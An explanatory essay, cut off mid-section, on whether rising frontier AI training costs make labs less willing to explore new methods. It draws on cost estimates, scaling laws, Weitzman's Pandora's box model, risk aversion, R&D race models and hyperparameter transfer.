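# How rising training costs affect exploration and risk-taking in frontier AI research

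## What a frontier training run costs and what counts as exploration

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a running chart of the most expensive training run in the field, shows that the computing for such a run cost less than a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions today. Some observers suspect that this increase is making labs cautious. When a single attempt costs this much, a lab may prefer a larger version of a method that already works to a new architecture or a speculative piece of safety research. The suspicion is reasonable, but there is evidence on both sides, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and what counts as caution.

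### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the same errors less likely. The average size of the error is called the loss.

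Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem, such as a programming task, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to a good score more likely in future. Labs use the term post-training for everything they do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Pretraining and post-training are both part of the final run, the training run that produces a released model. Before the final run, researchers do many smaller, cheaper test runs to see whether to include a change to the recipe. The recipe is the combination of architecture, data, training objective and settings.

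Scaling means putting more computing, data or parameters into a recipe that already works. Its appeal is that the gains are predictable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as computing grows. In their fit, loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing lowers it by about 11%, a modest gain for ten times the money. But some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so a lab could fit the curve on cheap runs and estimate the loss of an expensive one.

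Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the picture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and related the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. With α at about 0.34, as in the original fit, doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about a fifth. A run's compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can solve for the best balance between them. Hoffmann and colleagues did this and concluded that existing models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained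 on more than four times the data. It used about the same compute and performed better.

Scaling curves let a manager predict fairly well what loss a larger pretraining run on a familiar recipe will reach. An untried architecture has no such curve until someone pays for the training runs needed to plot it. Even for a familiar recipe, the curve predicts only the loss, while customers pay for a model's usefulness, which can be predicted much less reliably from the loss.

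### What one run costs

The standard historical figures come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University. Because chips remain useful after a run ends, the study counted only the value they lost during the run, assuming hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, plus the cost of electricity. Across 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million.

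The choice of method affects these cost estimates far more than their growth rate. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high on average, but the growth rate was similar, at 2.5-fold a year. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount they counted toward the run. They extended their trend and expected the first billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

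More recent data point to faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have risen more slowly than compute mostly because chips have improved, with each dollar spent on AI chips buying about 49% more performance every year since 2023.

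Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. The calculation multiplies 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of around $2 an hour. A separate calculation from depreciation and electricity gave the same total, but this is weak evidence that the total is right, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which is based on xAI's often vague public statements. The total does fit the trends, since growth from GPT-4's $40 million would have reached about $310 million by July 2025 at 2.4-fold a year and about $740 million at 3.5-fold.

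In July 2026, Poleg's chart, which draws on Epoch AI's database, still showed a record of roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. This doesn't show that costs have plateaued, because outsiders need details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration to estimate a cost, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing these for several of their most resource-intensive models. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put the price of training a frontier model much higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Patel gave no method, and Cisco sells network equipment to data centers. The half-billion-dollar figure has a calculation behind it, but the most expensive runs of late 2026 may well have cost more.

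Not all leading models cost record sums to train. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

### One run and a whole budget

The final training run accounts for a small part of what a frontier lab spends on computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users. Research compute covers test runs and the generation of training data as well as final runs, and Epoch AI estimated that final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure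 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Those rates are close to or above the growth in the cost of a run, which complicates the suspicion that expensive runs make labs cautious. A run that costs ten times as much is a much larger commitment for a lab whose budget has stayed the same, but a lab whose budget has also grown tenfold is risking the same fraction of its resources as before.

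A new flagship model doesn't always require a bigger training run than its predecessor. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less computing in its final run than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Most labs had used about a hundred times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a lab cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match that model with $20 million and $2 million.

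OpenAI could have tried the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model requires more experiments and more specially designed data, and rivals were already ahead in coding. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run became cheaper while developing better training methods became more expensive, so the price of final runs alone was a poor measure of how much the company was experimenting. Epoch AI expected the drop in the cost of final runs to be temporary, because labs would soon exhaust the cheap gains from post-training and return to larger runs.

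### Exploration and exploitation

The usual terms for this kind of choice, exploration and exploitation, come from the organizational theorist James March's 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March used exploration for activities such as search, experimentation and risk-taking, and exploitation for activities such as refinement, efficiency and execution. An organization needs both, and they compete for the same money and attention. Exploitation tends to produce results sooner and more reliably, and the people doing the work can see those results. An organization that repeats whatever has recently worked will therefore drift toward exploitation, which helps it in the short run but can ruin it in the long run.

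The drift from exploration toward exploitation that March describes can happen even when costs don't rise. If AI labs have become more conservative, they may have done so simply because they found something that works.

In AI research, exploration is work on options whose value is uncertain, while exploitation refines or expands something that already works. Pretraining a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, on the same kind of data with ten times the compute is exploitation. Trying to replace the transformer's central mechanism, which relates each token in a text to the others, with one that nobody has tested in a large model is exploration. It might lead to a better architecture, or it might take a year of work and a great deal of compute and produce nothing useful.

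The recent growth of reinforcement learning is harder to classify as scaling or exploration. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, by Palazzolo, reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Using ten times as much of a known method looks like plain scaling. But Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the research company Safe Superintelligence, said of the money going into reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." In the same November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he asked whether labs could find a more productive way to use their computing. Pretraining uses nearly all the text available, so researchers hardly have to choose their data. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to build and how to grade them, and Patel remarked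 that he knew of no relationship for reinforcement learning as clean as the power law for pretraining.

Whether a training run counts as exploration depends on how much the lab knew about the return before it spent the money, not on the size of the budget. That knowledge changes over time. The first attempts to train reasoning models were exploration, but once several labs had succeeded, another round of the same training on more problems of the same type was much closer to exploitation. Spending listed as "experiments" in a lab's accounts is also a poor measure of exploration, because many test runs only compare two data mixtures for a recipe the lab has already chosen.

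### Three claims that evidence can test

Sutskever also explained the reasoning behind the suspicion. He told Patel that companies love scaling because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". In his view, more data and computing will certainly produce something, while researchers sent away to come up with an idea may not find one.

The remark explains why scaling is attractive, but it concerns the predictability of the return and doesn't address the price of a run. The full hypothesis also requires that labs care more about predictability as runs become more expensive, and Sutskever did not make that claim. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, precisely because computers had become so large that another hundredfold increase would no longer transform the results. He founded a company that bets on research, so he also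 has an interest in that forecast.

The claim that labs have become more cautious can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. It can mean that labs spend a smaller share of their resources on exploration. Checking this would require a breakdown of research compute and staff time over several years, sorted by how uncertain the work was when it began. It can also mean that labs choose less novel projects, which one would judge by how far each project departs from earlier methods and how likely it seemed to fail. Or it can mean that the industry as a whole pursues fewer distinct directions, which one would check by counting the different architectures and training methods that all developers together test at a serious scale.

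Different measures of exploration can move in different directions. Suppose a lab with a research budget of $1 billion spends 20% of it on exploration, and three years later has $10 billion and spends 10%. The share has halved, but the amount has grown from $200 million to $1 billion, enough to fund projects the lab could not have considered before. Another lab might hold its share steady but spend it on ever smaller variations on the transformer, so that its work becomes less novel. If five labs each took a large gamble on the same new idea, all of them would be exploring, but the field would have only one new direction. And if labs with less computing power take more risks, as some argue, the field's range of methods could widen while the largest companies narrow theirs.

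Evidence for any of these claims would still not establish the cause. According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, OpenAI didn't apply its new methods to a larger model because it lacked the time, data and computing for experiments, and competitors were close behind. An outsider who saw only the smaller final run could easily have concluded that a larger one cost too much.

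## When a higher cost per attempt should make a lab cautious

An invented example helps to separate the price of a run from everything else that might make a lab cautious. Suppose a lab has money for one final run, which costs $1 billion whatever the recipe. The proven recipe reliably yields a model worth $2 billion to the lab. A new recipe has a 20% chance of yielding a model worth $8 billion, but if it fails, the model is worth only $0.2 billion. On average the new recipe brings in

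0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = $1.76 billion

A risk-neutral lab, which cares only about the average result, chooses the proven recipe because the new one's chance of success is slightly too low. At about 23%, the two recipes would be equally good on average. The price of the run doesn't affect this choice, because the lab pays the same $1 billion either way.

If every amount were ten times larger, the run would cost $10 billion, the proven recipe would yield $20 billion and the new one would average $17.6 billion. The ranking would stay the same, because multiplying every amount by the same factor doesn't change a choice that depends only on averages, even one with many steps. A higher cost therefore gives a risk-neutral lab no reason to become more cautious, as long as the payoffs grow in proportion.

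### What a test run is worth

A test run improves the new recipe's prospects because the lab can drop the recipe after a bad result. Suppose first that the test is perfect. One time in five it reveals a good recipe, and the lab earns $8 billion. Otherwise the lab falls back on the proven recipe and earns $2 billion:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = $3.2 billion

Without the test, the lab would have earned $2 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $1.2 billion for the test, which is more than the final run costs.

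Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test passes 80% of good recipes but also 20% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing recipe is good equals the probability that a recipe is good and passes, divided by the probability that a recipe passes.

- Chance of a pass: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
- Chance that a recipe that passes is good: (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.32 = 0.5
- Average payoff of the new recipe after a pass: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = $4.1 billion
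- Average payoff with the test: 0.32 × 4.1 + 0.68 × 2 = $2.67 billion

If the recipe fails the test, the chance that it is good drops to about 6%, and the lab uses the proven one. The test is worth $0.67 billion.

A weaker test might pass 60% of good recipes and 40% of bad ones.

- Chance of a pass: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44
- Chance that a recipe that passes is good: (0.2 × 0.6) / 0.44 = 0.27
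- Average payoff of the new recipe after a pass: 0.27 × 8 + 0.73 × 0.2 = $2.33 billion
- Average payoff with the test: 0.44 × 2.33 + 0.56 × 2 = $2.14 billion

This test is right more often than not, but it is worth only $0.14 billion. A pass raises the new recipe's chance of success to just 27%, barely above the 23% it needs to match the proven recipe. A test that passed 54% of good recipes and 46% of bad ones would be worth nothing, because the lab would choose the proven recipe whatever the result.

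Larger stakes make testing more valuable. When all payoffs are ten times larger, the better test is worth $6.7 billion and even the weak one is worth $1.4 billion. A lab that can still test ideas for $100 million should then test more of them, including ones that weren't worth testing before. So expensive final runs can be a reason to explore more, if tests stay cheap and informative.

Either condition can fail. The lab may need larger tests to detect effects that appear only in large models, and if the price of a test rises faster than the payoffs, fewer ideas are worth testing. Or the lab may keep its tests small while its final runs grow, which makes the tests worse at predicting the final results. In the original example, a $0.2 billion test is well worth its price if it sorts recipes 80 to 20, but not if it sorts them 60 to 40. Only evidence from real test runs can show how informative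 they are.

The business economist Rasmusen draws a related distinction between two kinds of risk. Uncertainty about how profitable a policy will be can help a company, because the company can abandon a policy that turns out badly. Noise in the company's cash flow hurts the company by obscuring when to abandon a policy. Both effects hold even if the company doesn't dislike risk. In the example, suppose the new recipe pays $8.8 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average is still $1.76 billion, but the wider spread of outcomes raises the value of a perfect test from $1.2 billion to $1.36 billion, which makes exploration more attractive. A noisier test would make exploration less attractive.

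### When a failure is hard to survive

A lab that runs the new recipe and fails has paid $1 billion for a model worth $0.2 billion. Whether it can absorb the loss depends on how much money it has. Economists call a decision-maker risk-averse if it would accept a lower average payoff to reduce uncertainty. A standard model assumes that the lab values the logarithm of its capital, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. Such a lab judges a gamble with two equally likely outcomes by the square root of the product of the capital it would have after each, instead of by their average.

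Suppose the new recipe has passed the better test, so it has an even chance of success and an average payoff of $4.1 billion, twice that of the proven recipe. A lab whose whole capital is $1 billion would end up with a certain $2 billion using the proven recipe, or with either $8 billion or $0.2 billion using the new one. It values that gamble the same as a certain √(8 × 0.2) = $1.26 billion, so it chooses the proven recipe. A lab with $10 billion would end up with a certain $11 billion using the proven recipe, or with either $17 billion or $9.2 billion using the new one. It values the gamble at √(17 × 9.2) = $12.5 billion, so it chooses the new recipe.

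If the price of the run and the payoffs then rise tenfold while this second lab's capital stays at $10 billion, it is in the smaller lab's position and also refuses. If its capital also rises tenfold, it accepts again. A risk-averse lab's caution therefore depends on the price of a run relative to what the lab can afford to lose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing budgets have roughly kept pace with the cost of a run, but a company with a large budget can't necessarily afford a large loss, since it may have committed the money years in advance or raised it from investors who expect quick results. A manager whose career depends on one run may also avoid a risk that the company could easily bear.

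### Fewer attempts, and the order in which to make them

A higher price also matters when it reduces how many things a lab can try. With a budget of $10 billion and runs at $1 billion each, a lab can try ten new recipes. If each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If a run costs $10 billion, the lab has one try and a 20% chance. The 89% figure depends heavily on the recipes succeeding or failing independently. Ten variations on the same mistaken idea will probably all fail, so a lab that could only afford variations on one idea loses less when it has to run fewer of them.

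The number of attempts can even reverse the choice between the two recipes. Suppose the original lab can afford two final runs, one after the other, and will release only the better model. If it starts with the new recipe, it can stop after a success and turn to the proven recipe after a failure. Its average gain, after paying for the runs, is

−1 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = $1.4 billion

If it starts with the proven recipe, it will still want to try the new one, because a 20% chance of improving its result by $6 billion is worth $1.2 billion and the run costs $1 billion. Its average gain is

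−2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = $1.2 billion

A lab that can afford only one run should use the proven recipe, but one that can afford two should start with the new recipe. The $0.2 billion advantage of starting with the new recipe comes entirely from the 20% chance of saving the cost of the second run.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the general problem. In his version, Pandora has a number of closed boxes. Each holds an unknown reward, costs something to open and may take time to reveal its contents. The rewards are independent. Pandora opens boxes one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found. Weitzman showed that she can give every box a score, which he called its reservation price, without looking at any of the others. If opening a box costs c and takes no time, its reservation price z satisfies

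c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the unknown reward and E stands for the average. If Pandora already had a reward of z, she would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. She should open boxes in order of z, highest first, and stop once her best reward so far is higher than the z of every closed box.

For a box that pays R with probability p and fails otherwise, the formula reduces to z = R − c/p, as long as the failure payoff is below z. The new recipe scores 8 − 1/0.2 = 3 and the proven recipe scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the new recipe comes first. The score of 3 is the average profit, in billions of dollars, that a lab would make if it had an endless supply of independent ideas like this one and tried them until one succeeded. It would need five runs on average, so it would spend $5 billion to get a model worth $8 billion.

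The rule favors high-variance options because the score doesn't depend on how bad a failure is. Whether the failed model is worth $0.2 billion or nothing, the lab moves on to the next option, and z stays at 3. A larger payoff from the best outcome raises z. Among options that either succeed or fail and have the same average net gain, the lab should first try the one least likely to succeed.

In Weitzman's own example, from industrial research, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either or both of two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, faster, better on average and less risky, yet the company should develop omega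 first. If alpha came first and saved only 55, the company would want to develop omega anyway, whereas a success with omega ends the search. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later research, explains the advantage in terms of information, since the result of the long shot is more useful for deciding what to do next. But starting with omega is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha, 56.3 compared with 55.9, so a company that got the order wrong would lose less than 1%.

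The formula also shows that a higher price can make even a risk-neutral lab cautious. If the price c of a run rises while the payoffs stay fixed, the new recipe's score falls five times as fast as the proven recipe's, because a success with the new recipe takes five runs on average. The scores are equal at $1.5 billion. Above that price, the lab should start with the proven recipe and then stop, because the chance of improving on $2 billion is worth only $1.2 billion, less than the price of another run. The hypothesis that higher costs make labs more cautious therefore has a sound basis when the cost of runs grows faster than the value of the resulting models.

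Weitzman acknowledged that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. It can fail if Pandora may open only some of the boxes, which is why a lab with a single run should prefer the proven recipe. Deadlines and risk aversion also push the best policy toward safer options. A longer wait for a result lowers a box's score, which counts against a new architecture that needs a year of engineering before anyone can judge it. If projects can earn money while the search continues, a cheap, low-risk one may deserve to come first even if the company expects to replace it later. A lab that needs revenue from its current models to pay for research is in much the same position. The model also leaves out the possibility that one experiment's result shows which related ideas are promising. Weitzman thought it plausible that such an experiment should move up the order, which would weaken the case for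 caution.

The threat of ruin reverses the preference for long shots. Weitzman covered this with an older puzzle about a machine that digs for gold and may break down for good after any mine. The machine should start with the mine that has the most gold relative to its probability of a breakdown. Suppose one mine has 10 units of gold and a 10% risk, and another has 40 units and an 80% risk. Starting with the safer mine yields 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 units on average, while starting with the richer one yields 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. The riskier mine should therefore come last, when the least gold is left to lose. A lab that would lose its funding after one failed flagship faces this kind of problem and has reason to take its safest profitable projects first.

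In Weitzman's model, Pandora must open a box before she can keep its reward, but a lab can put an untested change straight into a final run. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied a searcher with this extra choice and found that it can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop. Suppose the new recipe had a 50% chance of success before any test. A fail on the weak test would lower that chance to 40%, but the recipe would still be worth $3.3 billion on average, well above the proven one. The lab should skip the weak test and use the new recipe, since a fail wouldn't change its choice. A lab that skips tests may therefore be confident in its idea, while one that tests everything may have many ideas it doubts.

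### Leaders and followers

Competition can make a risky training recipe the better choice. Suppose customers buy only the best model, and a follower's proven recipe would produce a model slightly worse than the leader's. The follower would earn nothing from that recipe, so a new one with a 20% chance of overtaking the leader is better, even if it would produce worse models on average.

Economists have modeled this intuition as a race. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader in a long race chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one, and compared the follower to a losing team with nothing left to lose. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, let two players choose how much their relative position fluctuates but not its average direction. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind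 and play it safe when they are far enough ahead. In an earlier version, Anderson and Cabral (2004), *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, each player's income rises with its lead but is bounded, so a player far ahead is already near the maximum and has little to gain from a larger lead, while a player far behind is near the minimum and has little to lose.

These models give a reason for caution unrelated to the price of a run. A leading lab that avoids new architectures may do so because it is ahead, and it might do the same if its runs cost a tenth as much.

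*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) presents a companion model in which companies choose between research paths instead of levels of risk. Two companies with fixed research budgets each pick one of two paths. If both pick the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same. The leader prefers this because it has more to lose if the follower catches up than to gain by pulling further ahead. The follower prefers a different path, even a slightly less promising one, because the gap can close only if the two companies get different results. A follower's unusual architecture may therefore reflect its position in the race more than its confidence in the idea.

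The pattern depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the race is lopsided, but Anderson and Cabral also found a condition under which both players gamble when neither is far ahead, and one of them then soon dominates. It also assumes that the paths are about equally good. In Cabral's model of research paths, both companies take the same path if it is much more promising than the other, which might be how a field with a very successful recipe behaves. The results also depend on how the rewards grow. Cabral notes that the gap can shrink instead of growing if the players are impatient and rewards rise ever more steeply with the size of the lead. He also considered the assumption of only two players quite important. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can protect its position by copying every move of the boat behind it, but the best strategy against a whole fleet is much more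 complicated. Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, so their situation is closer to a fleet race.

The average progress a gamble brings also matters. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race between two players, each of whom can make steady progress, take a risky move whose average progress may be better or worse, or drop out. The player who is ahead when the race ends wins the whole prize. A follower who stays in always gambles, however poor the odds, because if it played it safe, the leader could do the same and the follower would bear the cost of a race it could not win. The leader plays it safe when the risky move brings no more progress on average than the steady one, and gambles when the average is high enough. In between, the leader gambles only when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to push it out.

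Unlike the other models of rivalry here, Liu's has an explicit cost of staying in the race. If the risky move adds π to average progress and its results vary with standard deviation σ, the leader gambles throughout when

π/σ ≥ ½ √(r + λ) · f(φ), where φ = λP/c

P is the prize, c is the cost of competing per unit of time, λ is the rate at which the leader wins, and r is the discount rate. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as φ increases, and is about 0.98 when φ is 10 and 0.68 when φ is 2. If costs rise fivefold while the prize stays the same, φ falls from 10 to 2 and the return that the leader needs before it will gamble falls by about 30%. A more expensive race can therefore make the leader more willing to take risks. But Liu also shows that when the risky move is a poor one on average, the follower gives up at a smaller gap as costs rise relative to the prize. Higher costs could therefore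 leave fewer risk-takers in the field even if no surviving company becomes more cautious.

Competition does not necessarily produce the right amount of risk for society. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, found in a simple contest model that competing companies take less risk than would be best for society, which contradicted much of the earlier theory. This can be true even when followers take more risk than leaders.

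Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants in a game simulating an AI race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were ahead chose the unsafe move less often when both players had just moved safely. This effect was barely significant in one version of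 the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). A more reliable finding was that players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that followers take more risks, and it concerns shortcuts on safety, which a lab could take while still using conventional training methods.

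## What small test runs can and cannot show

In the invented example, a test that sorted recipes 80 to 20 was worth almost five times as much as one that sorted them 60 to 40. Drug researchers use the term predictive validity for how well a cheap test predicts the result that matters. The predictive validity of AI test runs depends heavily on what the lab is testing. A lab can choose the learning rate of a huge model from runs that cost very little, but a new architecture can do well in every affordable test and still do worse than expected at full size.

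### How an idea reaches a final run

A researcher with an idea usually starts by training two small models that differ only in the proposed change and comparing their losses. The difference is usually small. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, a change that helps as much as 20% more compute lowers the loss by slightly less than 1%, and a badly chosen setting in either model can hide a difference of that size or create one. In *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), most of the apparent gain from a new way of setting weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero, came from poor tuning of the standard method.

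If the idea still looks promising, researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes, fit a curve to each recipe's losses and extend the curves to the size of the final run. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, describes this work in unusual detail in *MiniMax-01* (2025). To compare attention mechanisms, it trained models of six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens each. The final model was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) for each token. To choose its size, MiniMax fitted curves to models with 44 million to 1.2 billion active parameters. The curves became less reliable at 9.3 billion, so MiniMax changed the formula before settling on 45.9 billion active parameters.

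The next step is to test the change together with the other changes the lab plans to adopt, because gains do not simply multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a set of improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient when combined, compared with the 21.7 times expected from their separate effects. Two changes may solve the same problem, and the lab can find this out only by running the whole recipe. That run also has to be large enough to expose trouble that small models don't have, such as unstable training.

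After small test runs, the lab commits to a design. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), developers can typically train a frontier model only once at the largest scale. They can pause and repair a run, but they can't cheaply replace the architecture halfway through.

### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

Test runs work best for hyperparameters, the settings that a lab chooses before training. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training can break down. Trying dozens of values on a frontier model would require dozens of full-scale runs, so labs want to find the best value on a small model and use it on the large one. This fails in an ordinary network because the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. *Tensor Programs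 V* (Yang et al., 2022) reports that it shifted by roughly a factor of ten when a simple network grew from 256 to 8,192 units per layer.

A setting tuned on a small network can be wrong for a larger one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a network adds up n independent random numbers that average zero and multiplies the sum by a setting c. The typical size of the sum grows in proportion to √n. If c = 0.1 works best for 100 numbers, then 0.01 works best for 10,000, and keeping 0.1 would make the output ten times too large. But if the researcher writes c as α/√n and tunes α instead, the best α is 1 in both cases, so the value found on the small network also works on the large one.

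Real networks need a different correction in each layer. In a wide network with standard settings, one update can make the final outputs far too large while changing the representations of individual words by a normal amount. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network controls the outputs but leaves the word representations almost untrained. Yang and colleagues used maximal update parametrization, or μP, which scales each layer's initial values and learning rate with its width so that an update has about the same effect at any width. A lab sets up the large model this way, tunes a small version of it and copies the tuned settings to the large one.

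In their largest demonstration, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, which then performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. The new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning. The method doesn't cover settings that guard against overfitting, and the small model needs some minimum width, depth and training time.

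Yang and colleagues pointed out that the usefulness of transfer is odd, because it requires a small model to have nearly the same best settings as a large one but perform much worse. The best settings apparently stabilize at a modest width, while performance keeps improving as the model gets wider. The researchers had no theory of why this happens or where else to expect it, so the method's success with learning rates is no reason to think that small models also reveal which architecture is best.

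Predicting a large model's performance is a separate problem, and OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is the best-known early success. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to results from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. At GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million, a ten-thousandth is about $4,000. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It found other abilities harder to predict, including one task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

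Researchers now transfer training settings from small models to large ones in two ways. They fit a formula for how the best learning rate changes with scale, or they rescale the network, as μP does, so that the best rate stays the same (*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, 2026). *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* gives μP rules for mixture-of-experts models. Other recent work has found transfer to be more limited than first promised. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP helps mainly in the early stages of training unless the lab also adjusts the weight decay. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the small model has to train on the same dataset as the large one, which usually means far more data than is efficient for its size.

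The remaining errors are small but can still be expensive. In *Tune the Baseline First*, a formula fitted to models with 15 million and 28 million parameters predicted a setting 1.3 to 1.5 times the best one for a 94-million-parameter model, which raised the loss by at most 0.2%. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, making up 0.2% takes about 4% more compute, which would cost about $20 million on a $500 million run.

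### Whether great ideas need much computing

Expensive final runs would not hinder exploration if small tests were as informative about new ideas as they are about learning rates. Sutskever came close to arguing this in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He noted that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, used two graphics processors (GPUs). No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs, which he put at about two of today's. He said that research needs some computing power, but not obviously the largest amount available, although more helps a company build the best product.

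Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous immediately, but became the standard architecture because people validated it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company without a frontier lab's compute could tell which of its 50 ideas was the next transformer and which would fail at scale. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others, since rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

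Both can be right, because inventing an architecture and showing that it deserves a final run are different tasks with different costs. The two-GPU figure also comes from a case selected for its success, the small experiment that led to the transformer. Nobody has a list of the small experiments that looked equally good and led nowhere, or of the good ideas that people abandoned after a poor small result.

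### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the transformer's advantage a small experiment could have shown. They expressed the advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, which is f if a new method needs compute C/f to match what an old method achieves with C. A small test can accurately measure a gain that is the same at every scale, but if the gain grows with C, the test will underestimate the gain in the final run.

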